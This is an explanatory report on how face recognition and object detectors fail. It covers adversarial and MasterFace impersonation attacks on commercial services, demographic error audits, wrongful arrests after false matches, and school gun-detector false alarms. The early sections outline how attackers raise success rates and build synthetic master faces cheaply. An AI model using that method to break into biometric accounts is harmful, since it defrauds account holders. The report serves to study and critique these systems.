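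Success rates also fell on commercial services. One attack succeeded 72.0% of the time in the usual laboratory test but only 13.1% of the time against Face++, close to the 13.0% found in the laboratory test with alignment. On Amazon Rekognition, laboratory rates of 100% and 72% fell to 18% and 8%. An attacker can recover much of this loss by including alignment when calculating the attack, as expectation over transformation does with viewing angles. On Face++, this raised the success rate by 27 percentage points in one comparison and 43 in another.

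Many tests of impersonation used decision thresholds that were too lenient. Ten of the 13 methods that Parlayıcı and colleagues examined used the same four thresholds, which should have let in 1% of strangers but let in between 2.3% and 5.4% when the network received whole photographs. When the researchers corrected the thresholds, the success rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1% for one published method and from 31.6% to 14.7% for another.

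Some papers that test commercial services report similarity scores instead of success rates. *Adv-CPG* (2025), for example, gives average scores of about 77.5 out of 100 on Face++ and 63.0 on Aliyun for pictures meant to resemble someone else. These averages do not show how many pictures would count as a match at a given threshold.

Rate limits also slow attacks that rely on queries. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports that commercial plans for Face++ start at about three requests per second. At that rate, an attack that needs 3.78 million queries, like the most demanding one on Inception v3, would take about two weeks. One that needs 1,000 would take less than six minutes, so the limit stops only attacks that need many queries.

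An impostor can also exploit the service without altering anyone's photograph. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic faces designed to match as many people as possible. The attacker pays for access to the same commercial service as the target, compares faces with one another to learn how the service groups them, and generates a small set of faces that together match many people. In tests on systems built on Amazon Rekognition and on open-source models, the attack cost at most $100 in fees.

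With 5 to 30 login attempts, these faces succeeded 1.75 to 9.5 times as often as ordinary photographs of strangers. The chance of getting into any one account was still small. If the system's threshold lets in one stranger in 100,000, thirty attempts with ordinary faces would open about 3 accounts in 10,000, and a 9.5-fold increase would raise this to about 3 in 1,000. The method would be more useful to someone who can try many accounts than to someone trying to impersonate a particular person.

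### Attacks outside research

Researchers carried out all these attacks on cars and face recognition, so the success rates do not show how often anyone tries such attacks outside research. McAfee thought someone could feasibly use its method to cause harm, but called the work "highly academic".

NIST's taxonomy describes a real case in which people who made fraudulent web pages relied on simple image edits to fool a detector. The 100 examples came only from pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, which left out any that fooled it completely, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such attacks are.

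Crude methods can also work on cars. McAfee's strip of tape is one example. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) reports another, in which a traffic sign projected from a drone made a Mobileye 630 PRO issue a false notification. Someone who only wants a car to display the wrong speed limit may find a fake sign easier to use than an optimised pattern. Optimisation is more useful when other people must not recognise the object as a sign, as with the posters that look like street art.

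A lack of reported attacks on cars would be weak evidence that nobody has tried one. A driver who sees the wrong speed limit on the dashboard has little reason to suspect an attack, and the car may not keep the image that caused the error. To show that someone had used an optimised pattern, investigators would need to recover it and compare its effect with that of an ordinary pattern of the same size.

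## Whom and what do classifiers misrecognise when nobody attacks them?

Researchers audit classifiers by counting their mistakes on unaltered pictures separately for each group of people or kind of object. The best-known audit tested programs that guess a person's sex, not face recognition programs.

### Guessing a person's sex

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in the spring of 2017. Existing collections of test faces were mostly of light-skinned people, so the researchers built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and they called the first three types lighter and the last three darker. The table shows the share of portraits whose gender each program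 misclassified.

| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Results sorted by sex alone or by skin type alone would have hidden much of this. Microsoft's program misclassified 10.7% of all women and 12.9% of all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women.

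Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether photo quality explained the difference, because the portraits from the African parliaments generally had lower resolution and more varied poses. They looked separately at South Africa, where 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned members had portraits of similar quality. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that group and made no other errors.

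They did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors, since it may go together with face shapes or styles of dress that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) tested whether skin colour was the cause by changing the skin tone in photographs, and found little effect on the answers. Its evidence pointed instead to differences in lips, eyes and cheeks.

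These error rates come from 2017 products and cannot be used to estimate face recognition errors. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) found that a false match between two different people was less likely if a program had misjudged the sex of one of them.

### False matches and missed matches

NIST (2019) tested face recognition on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. When it compared images of different people, it used the same threshold for every group, taken from a separate experiment with police mugshots. NIST's main finding was that false positive rates differed much more between groups than false negative rates did. False positive rates often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by a factor of less than 3.

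False positives were generally most common among people from East Asia, West Africa and East Africa, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. This suggests that training data matters, although the companies' training sets were not public and NIST could not test the explanation directly.

NIST's current comparison, last updated in March 2025, measures the two errors in separate experiments. To measure false positives, NIST compares good portraits of different people who share a sex, age group and region of birth, across 50 such groups. It attributes these errors mainly to anatomical similarity between faces. To measure false negatives, it compares medium-quality photographs taken at airport immigration desks with good portraits of the same people, at a stricter threshold. An algorithm with similar false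 positive rates across groups may still have a higher false negative rate for people from some regions.

### How the gap changes with the threshold

In December 2025, Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, published a test of the Cognitec algorithm that police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, ran the test and described it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). NPL used photographs of 401 actors, extras and police cadets to search a database of about 180,000 custody images, divided equally between women and men and between Asian, Black and White people.

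In 3,513 searches, the person was in the database. Without a threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in all but three of these. Another 3,914 searches were for people who were not in the database, and the table shows how often those searches returned a wrong person above the threshold.

| Group | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
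| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black women was about 99 times the rate for White women. At 0.70, it was less than five times as high, but the difference had grown from about 10 percentage points to 57. Lowering the threshold therefore narrowed the gap as a ratio but widened it in percentage points. The ratio of 99 is also very uncertain, because the 0.1% rate for White women probably comes from a single search.

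The strictest threshold, 0.90, eliminated false positives but introduced a racial gap in how often the algorithm missed people who were in the database. It missed 13.1% of Black people, 8.7% of White people and 2.1% of Asian people. Black women had far more false positives than Black men at 0.80. At 0.90, the algorithm missed more Black men (17.0%) than Black women (9.9%), although this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

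In a police search, a false positive can make a suspect of somebody whose photograph is already in the database. NPL calculated which groups these people would come from if police search images had the same mix of groups as arrests in England and Wales. Black women would be the subject of 1% of searches, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would make up 9% of the people wrongly ranked first. White men would be the subject of 69% of searches and make up 29% of the people wrongly ranked first. The actual shares would differ because a real database, unlike the one in NPL's calculation, does not contain equal numbers of each group.

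Police forces run about 25,000 searches a month against roughly 19 million images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The database is about a hundred times larger than the one in NPL's test, which gives each search more chances of a false match. The ministry also says that the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, if that person is in the database. In NPL's test, the rate was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and higher only at lower thresholds. If the ministry's figure comes from the same test, police were using a threshold below 0.80, where the groups differed considerably.

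The ministry and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to disclose the threshold, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The council had ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias, but reversed the order a month later, after forces complained of fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. These percentages don't show how many of the lost matches were correct, so they aren't enough to judge the harm done by the higher threshold.

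In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), a minister dated the first draft findings to March 2024. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

### The reply that good algorithms have small gaps

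The Security Industry Association, which represents security companies, objects in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that a few poor algorithms have damaged the whole technology's reputation. It points out that in 2019 NIST named six suppliers whose search algorithms had no detectable differences in false positives between demographic groups. It argues that no supplier could have achieved this if the bias were inherent in face recognition.

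NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the algorithm chosen to replace Cognitec's on the same set of faces, and its results support the association. At every threshold between 3052 and 3981 on the algorithm's own scale, it found everyone who was in the database and never returned a match for anyone who was not. Even at a much lower threshold, where 5% of searches produced a false positive, only age made a significant difference to that rate, which was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those over 41. At a much higher threshold, the algorithm missed 7.5% of Black people, 4.8% of White people and 2.6% of Asian people.

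But a good algorithm helps only if it is installed. The police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told Biometric Update that its later versions were more accurate and much less biased. Slides by Grother, who ran NIST's tests, list the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

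Police photographs are also often worse than NPL's. The test pictures were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas police take many of theirs from security cameras, doorbells and phones. NPL warns that image quality changes the scores, so police may have to adjust the threshold. If blurred photographs lower the scores of true matches, a threshold that missed nobody in the test will start to miss people, and lowering it to find them may bring back false positives. The range of thresholds that gave no errors in NPL's test could become narrower or disappear on such images.

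A perfect score also does not rule out rare errors. Even if the roughly 3,900 searches had been independent, zero false positives would be compatible with a true rate as high as 1 in 1,300. The uncertainty is larger than that because the searches used several photographs of the same 401 people.

### Cameras in the street

Live facial recognition systems compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, without control over the lighting or the angle of the face. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video from 2022, in which the same volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff nearly 4,000 times in total. With a watchlist of 180,000 faces and a threshold of 55, the Corsight algorithm recognised people on the list 89% of the time. It raised seven false alerts when the volunteers were not on the list.

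The seven alerts involved three people: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. Each volunteer made about ten walks, and the group averages imply that the woman accounted for five of the alerts. The system would therefore have flagged her on about half her walks, even though the average rate across all volunteers was 0.17%.

At this threshold, NPL found no statistically significant difference between groups and called the algorithm equitable. But only three people were affected, so the test could have detected only a very large difference. At a threshold of 50 there were 21 false alerts, and the variation between groups was significant. The rate was 2.67% for Black women and zero for White people.

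The length of the watchlist affects whether NPL calls such a gap unfair. British police guidance suggests no more than one false alert per 1,000 people in most operations. At a threshold of 50, NPL expects a false alert rate for Black women of about 1 in 375 with 18,000 faces on the list and 1 in 3,700 with 1,800. It therefore considers the longer list inequitable and the shorter one equitable, although the rate for Black women would be the same multiple of the average in both cases.

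The algorithm recognised Black men most often (94% of walks) and White men least often (86%), but this difference was not significant either. Recognition varied slightly more between days and places, from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. More Black volunteers attended on the day at Piccadilly Circus, so good conditions there may account for part of the difference between groups.

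University of Cambridge researchers found a similar pattern when they recruited nearly 200 people to walk past cameras during an Essex Police operation. The system recognised only about half of those on the watchlist, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black people than people from other ethnic groups. The force suspended its use of the cameras and later said that an update had probably solved the problem. According to Essex Police (2026), both studies found the algorithm best at recognising Black men, but only the Cambridge result was statistically significant.

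At its strictest threshold, Cognitec's algorithm failed to recognise Black people more often than others, so which group is recognised more often can differ between products. When a system recognises Black people at a higher rate, a wanted Black person is more likely to be stopped than a wanted White person who walks past the same camera, although the higher rate is not a mistake about any individual.

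Records from actual operations are harder to interpret. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts from 3.1 million images. Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black or from another ethnic minority. Judging whether that is disproportionate would require knowing the ethnic makeup of the watchlist and of the people who walked past the cameras.

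### Wrong labels for people and objects

Programs that label whole pictures can mistake people for animals. In June 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had put pictures of him and a friend, both Black, in an album called "Gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label. *Wired* found in 2018 that searches for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing, even in a collection full of animal photographs, and *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that the app still could not find gorillas.

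Removing the label "gorilla" stops a classifier from wrongly applying it to people, but also from identifying real gorillas. The underlying network may still confuse the two.

OpenAI tested for the same error in CLIP, a model that scores a picture against any list of labels the user writes. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gave it 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race. They added labels for animals, such as "gorilla", and for crime, such as "thief", to the ordinary ones. CLIP chose an animal label for 4.9% of all faces, including about 14% of Black faces and less than 8% of faces in every other racial group. It chose a crime label for 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women.

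People under 20 also received many of these labels, but the number fell sharply when the researchers added "child" to the list. The choice of labels therefore influences the errors. CLIP is an old model, and these percentages do not describe its successors.

DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, tested six publicly available services on photographs of household items from 264 homes in 50 countries. The services made about 10% more errors on items from homes with a monthly income below $50 than on those from homes with more than $3,500. They were 15 to 20% better at recognising items from the United States than items from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Some items, such as dish soap, look different from place to place, and others appear in different settings, such as a toothbrush kept outside the bathroom.

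Pedestrian detectors miss some people more than others. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern found that detection was about 5 percentage points less accurate for people with darker skin. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight detectors and found that the detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults, and people with darker skin 7.5 points more often than people with lighter skin. These were research detectors working on single images, so the figures are not miss rates for any car on sale.

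### Where the differences come from

Unbalanced image collections do harm in testing as well as in training. In IJB-A, a US government collection of test faces, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, while 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. IBM's program misclassified 12.1% of the people in the balanced collection used in *Gender Shades*. With the same error rates for each group, it would have misclassified about 5% of people in a collection with IJB-A's mix. A developer who tested only on a collection like IJB-A would have had little reason to look for a problem.

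A camera's default settings often suit lighter skin better, as Buolamwini and Gebru note, and can cause the under-exposure that leads to missed matches for people with dark skin.

Anatomical similarity, NIST's explanation for false matches, does not fully explain them. In NPL's test, Idemia's algorithm separated the faces perfectly, while Cognitec's confused some of them at thresholds of 0.85 and below. Since the faces differed enough for Idemia's algorithm to tell them apart, Cognitec's must have learned to measure those differences poorly.

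Groups with different scores then have different error rates at a single threshold. With Cognitec's algorithm, Black women at a threshold of 0.85 and White men at 0.75 had similar false positive rates, 1.2% and 1.6%. But an operator who used those two thresholds would miss a larger share of the Black women in the database (2.0%) than of the White men (0.7%). The system would also need to classify each face by group, and it would sometimes get that wrong.

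### What these errors share with attacks

Adversarial examples and ordinary misrecognition both show that a classifier can rely on something other than what people see. Both can also be specific to one model. Nakkiran's adversarial "bugs" fooled one network and hardly any others. Similarly, Cognitec's algorithm confused faces that Idemia's told apart. An attacker can also use ordinary errors, as the designers of synthetic master faces did when they looked for faces that a service tends to group together.

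Better lighting, a newer algorithm or more varied training photographs can reduce the errors these audits found, and the improvement lasts as long as the people and conditions stay similar. But an attacker can respond to a change by searching again for inputs that the new model misclassifies.

A person misrecognised without an attack also has no adversarial pattern to take off. Such a pattern has to be optimised to keep working from many angles, whereas the woman whom Corsight's algorithm mistook for someone else on half her walks had done nothing to her appearance. She could be mistaken for someone else again at the next camera that used the algorithm.

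## What happens when a false match or false alarm reaches the police?

Several people have to act before a wrong face match leads to an arrest, and any of them could stop the mistake. An investigator runs a search with a camera image, someone picks a candidate from the results, and a detective looks for other evidence and applies for a warrant. A false alarm from a gun detector leaves less time to catch the error, because armed officers may set off within minutes.

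### From a car park camera to 86 days in jail

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. His was the first arrest after a false face recognition match to become widely known. The software had matched a poor still from the shop's camera with an old driving licence photograph of him. Police then put his photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. The line-up had little chance of correcting the software's error, because the contractor was working from the same video.

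Jalil Richardson lost far more time, spending over 80 days in jail. In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he had met in a grocery store car park, then learned it was stolen. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, investigators ran footage from the car park through face recognition software, which flagged Richardson as an "85 percent match". He lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. Reason could identify only one other investigative step, a photo line-up that police showed to the witness and the witness's brother.

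Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He told a local television station that he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

Face recognition scores measure similarity, so an "85 percent match" does not mean an 85% chance that Richardson was the seller. A score of 85 is weak evidence if many strangers in the database would score as high. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports that the software identified Richardson "at 85 percent accuracy", but a single result cannot have an accuracy.

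Biometric Update also cites a local report that a deputy compared the man in the footage with a fake Georgia identity card used in the sale. It is unclear whether the card showed Richardson's face. If it did, the software may have recognised him correctly, and the mistake was assuming that the man on the card was the man in the car park.

His employer's time cards could have cleared him before the arrest. Richardson says nobody contacted him to ask whether he had been in Florida.

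### How a lookalike affects the line-up

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, argues that a photo line-up cannot serve its purpose of providing evidence independent of the software when the suspect comes from a face search. It makes this argument in a lawsuit on behalf of Robert Dillon, another man whom Florida police arrested after a wrong match.

A face search returns the people in the database who look most like the person in the footage. If the culprit is not among them, the top candidate is an innocent person who resembles the culprit. Police then place the candidate's photograph in a line-up with "fillers", which are pictures of people known to be innocent. They choose fillers who look like the candidate rather than the culprit. The candidate is therefore likely to look more like the person the witness remembers than any of the fillers do.

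Suppose, for illustration, that witnesses pick the real culprit from a line-up 60% of the time, and pick an innocent suspect with no special resemblance to the culprit 10% of the time. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent. If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike and witnesses pick him 50% of the time, a pick is only 1.2 times as likely if the suspect is guilty, so it is almost no evidence of guilt. A second witness adds little, because the same resemblance can mislead both.

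The problem probably grows with the size of the database, as the number of false matches does. Florida's shared system, FACESNXT, holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photos, and uses algorithms from Idemia.

The ACLU is a party to the dispute, and its argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size. A witness who had known the culprit for years would probably reject a lookalike, while one who had seen a stranger for a minute might not. Police could also reduce the effect by choosing fillers who resemble the person in the footage. Researchers could measure the remaining effect by comparing how often witnesses pick innocent suspects found by a face search with how often they pick innocent suspects found by other means.

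### Three agencies and one arrest

Dillon's case shows how responsibility can be spread across several organisations. Police in Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's. An investigator from a different force, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran grainy surveillance pictures through face recognition. A third agency, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, maintains the shared database. The Jacksonville Beach police then arrested Dillon, who lived and worked about 300 miles away.

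Dillon told the police that he had been nowhere near the restaurant. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, the match was the main evidence they used against this alibi. The alibi, which placed him 300 miles away, should have made them doubt the match. Their response looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Dillon was later cleared, and the ACLU sued the Jacksonville Beach police and others in June 2026.

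The agencies reply that face recognition was never meant to justify an arrest. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office said it was wrong to assume that the software had been the deciding factor in Richardson's case, because its detectives use every available resource. Sheriff T.K. Waters had said of Dillon's case that if anyone offered him a face recognition hit as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. The Pinellas office says that the results "are never 'matches'" and that failing to investigate further is "a people problem".

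These replies describe a sensible procedure, but in Richardson's case the only known investigative steps were the search and a line-up. If the ACLU is right about line-ups, both pieces of evidence depended on the same resemblance. The sheriff's office could rebut this by naming other evidence against him.

Biometric Update agrees that the software is not at fault and blames the police. It cites another warrant, issued for a Tennessee woman who had never been to the state where she was wanted. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks the technology is too dangerous for the police to use at all. Finding out how often officers skip the independent investigation could narrow this disagreement. Better supervision might be enough if they rarely skip it, but if they often do so despite clear rules, a procedure that depends on their diligence would not protect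 people like Dillon.

By June 2026, the ACLU had identified at least 15 people arrested since 2019 because of bad face recognition results. This is a minimum, since a defendant may never learn that police ran a search. The count also doesn't include how many searches police ran or how many led to the right person, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. But at least two of the cases, Dillon's and Richardson's, involved searches by the same sheriff's office, which suggests that local practice matters.

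### When the software finds the right face

In a later Jacksonville case, the software matched the face correctly, but the police arrested the wrong man. An undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl on Skout, a dating app, received two photographs from a man trying to arrange a meeting. The sheriff's office searched for the face in FACESNXT and arrested the candidate it found, a 38-year-old assistant manager at a supermarket. A known sex offender had copied the photographs from the man's Facebook page.

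The man spent time in jail before he posted bail. A court then ordered him to live apart from his children, one of them an infant, and he lost his job. The Florida newspaper that uncovered the case withheld his name so that he might still find work.

A more accurate algorithm would have led the police to the same man, perhaps with more confidence. The mistake was inferring that the man in the picture had sent it. Anyone can send a photograph of somebody else, so the police needed evidence about who controlled the account.

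Under all the usual measures of face recognition, this would count as a true match, whatever group the man belonged to and whatever threshold the police had set.

### Kenwood High School, minute by minute

Gun-detection software searches for an object instead of a person, and a school may use it on thousands of camera feeds at once. Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced a system from Omnilert in 2023 and had it running in all its schools by spring 2024. When the software flags a possible firearm, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image and decide whether to forward it to the school district's safety department, which validates or cancels the alert. Only a validated alert should lead to a call to the police.

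On 20 October 2025, four Black teenagers were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of Doritos. The times in the table come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, except the 7:21 dispatch time, which comes from the students' later complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

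| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 | Omnilert sends an alert to school and police staff |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

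Human review identified the false alarm within two minutes, but the police still came 17 minutes after it was cancelled. According to the complaint, at least six police cars arrived, and many officers had drawn their guns. They made the four teenagers kneel, handcuffed and searched them, and found no gun.

The alert still had an effect after it was cancelled because of how the notifications worked. According to The Banner, which quotes the report by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, five people from the school system and ten from the police received the alert. Most did not help decide whether it was real. The district sends alerts and cancellations to principals "for awareness purposes", so a principal can see a picture of a supposed gunman before anyone in the safety department has assessed it.

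Kenwood's principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the cancellation message. The principal told investigators she noticed the message only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

She should have contacted the safety department, but she called the school's police officer instead. It was after school hours, so he passed the information to the precinct. What had begun as a program's uncertain judgement was now an ordinary emergency call, and officers responded to it as a report of a person with a weapon. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also cites the report's finding that the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved.

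The district also said it had trained administrators, but investigators could not confirm this because it produced no attendance records. They recommended training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November.

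### What set off the alarm?

The inspector general's report disputes the claim in most headlines that the software mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. It attributes the alert to the movement of Allen's hand, including its position and angle, and describes an unidentified item that extended slightly beyond his fingers near his hip or pocket. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) also cites the object's reflective properties. An Omnilert spokesperson had blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image.

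These accounts can all be true, since the item in his hand was the bag. The software gives no reason for an alert. To find out what triggered it, engineers could rerun the footage with the bag edited out, then with the bag in place but the hand at a different angle, and see which change made the alert disappear.

According to the complaint, the software gave a 90% probability that a firearm was present. The county's figures make it doubtful that nine in ten alerts with this score involve firearms, but the figures cover all alerts above the threshold, not only those scored at 90%.

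According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring system filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the county's schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. So for every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the schools, and fewer than four of those required notifying the police.

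Some press accounts changed the meaning of the second figure. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* says the inspector general found that 99% of alerts were false positives, and WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* attributes a similar claim to the lawsuit. But an alert can be useful without requiring the police. Some alerts in Baltimore County showed replica weapons, which a school would probably want to know about even when police aren't needed. The share of alerts caused by harmless objects may still be very high, but the inspector general's figure does not measure it.

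In WMAR-2 News's *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says the county has 12 false positives a day. Spread over its 165 schools, that would be about one every two weeks at each school. If that figure is right, the principal had probably seen false alerts before, but she treated this one as real.

### Whether race played a part

After receiving complaints that the software targeted students of colour, the inspector general's office concluded that the system "did not show any bias". According to The Banner, this is because the program analyses moving objects and does not use anyone's race or gender.

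That argument is too weak to support the conclusion. Face recognition programs do not take race as an input either, and many of them make far more errors on some groups than on others. A gun detector could do the same if, for example, a dark object were harder to distinguish from a dark hand in poor light. To check, an investigator would have to count false alerts by group and compare them with how often people from each group appear on camera. The finding does not establish whether Omnilert's detector has unequal error rates.

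Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also raised a concern about race that testing the software cannot resolve. He doubts that the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white.

### The lawsuit and the replies

The four students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its Board of Education and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which is one of the organisations representing the students. The students allege that officers unlawfully stopped and searched them, that the schools lacked adequate procedures and that Omnilert was negligent. They want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using the system until they have proper procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. No court has ruled on these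 claims.

Accounts differ on what the principal knew. Engel says the principal overrode the cancellation, while school officials and the inspector general say she did not know about it. According to the complaint, as IBTimes UK reports it, she did not acknowledge the notice, which fits either version. The failure was mostly hers if she saw the notice and ignored it, but if a phone screen hid it from her, much of the fault lies with the design of the alert and the procedure of sending it to her.

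The complaint also says the responding officers had the picture of Allen but did not look at it before drawing their guns. One officer reportedly told the students afterwards that "AI is not the best", and another swore about "Omnilerts" in the plural. These remarks suggest that some officers already had a low opinion of the alerts.

Accounts also differ on the order of events and on how many students police searched. The school district's timeline puts the alert's cancellation 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* says the safety department cancelled the alert after confirming there was no weapon, but readers could take its account to mean that the cancellation followed the search. The article says police searched one of the four students, while the complaint says they searched all four.

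CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* quotes Omnilert as saying in October 2025 that its system had "operated as designed", and the school superintendent as saying much the same. They are right that the software is supposed to flag doubtful objects and leave the decision to people. But the Omnilert employee who looked at the image also let it through, and the district had set up the system to notify administrators and police immediately when that happened. If principals received only validated alerts, this one would never have reached Kenwood's principal, but in a real emergency she would have had less time to lock the doors.

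After the lawsuit, Omnilert apologised to the students and said that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. It defended sending anything that might be a firearm for review, saying that missing a real gun would be the worst outcome. The company therefore accepts many false alarms in order to miss fewer guns, so students' safety depends heavily on the people and procedures that handle each alert afterwards.

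### A clarinet passes the human check

At Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, human reviewers failed to stop a false alarm. The school uses a detector from ZeroEyes, whose software is trained on images of more than 100 types of firearm. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the detector mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. Analysts at the company's monitoring centre are supposed to confirm each detection before they notify a school or the police, but the alert went through, and the school entered a "code red" lockdown while police responded.

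The principal told parents there had been no threat, but asked them to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon". Her message implies that the student had been holding the clarinet like a gun. If so, the picture may have misled the analyst for the same reason it misled the software. A second opinion adds little when the same resemblance misleads both observers, as with a lookalike in a photo line-up.

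Human reviewers find it harder to check an alert when they have to do it quickly. In such systems, the whole process, from capturing the image to human validation and sending officers, reportedly takes less than five seconds, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. The Baltimore County officials who recognised the crisps took up to two minutes.

### The gun that no alert reported

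On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, fired ten shots in the cafeteria with a pistol. He killed Josselin Corea Escalante, a 16-year-old student, wounded another student and then killed himself. The school had an active Omnilert system, which did not detect the gun.

Omnilert has explained the miss in two slightly different ways. It told CBS News that the gun was not visible to the camera and that no camera-based system could have detected it. It told Undark that the location had cameras, but that the student had not brandished the gun in view of any camera "running visual gun detection". Omnilert has since advised schools to turn on detection for every eligible camera where they can. If a camera without the software had a view of the gun, the miss resulted from how the school and its suppliers had set up the system. If no camera had a view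 of it, only a different kind of security, such as a metal detector, could have found the gun.

In May 2026, a student injured in the shooting sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. The complaint alleges that the technology was running but failed to identify the handgun before the first shot, and that Omnilert had not properly disclosed how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit the system. These claims are also unproven.

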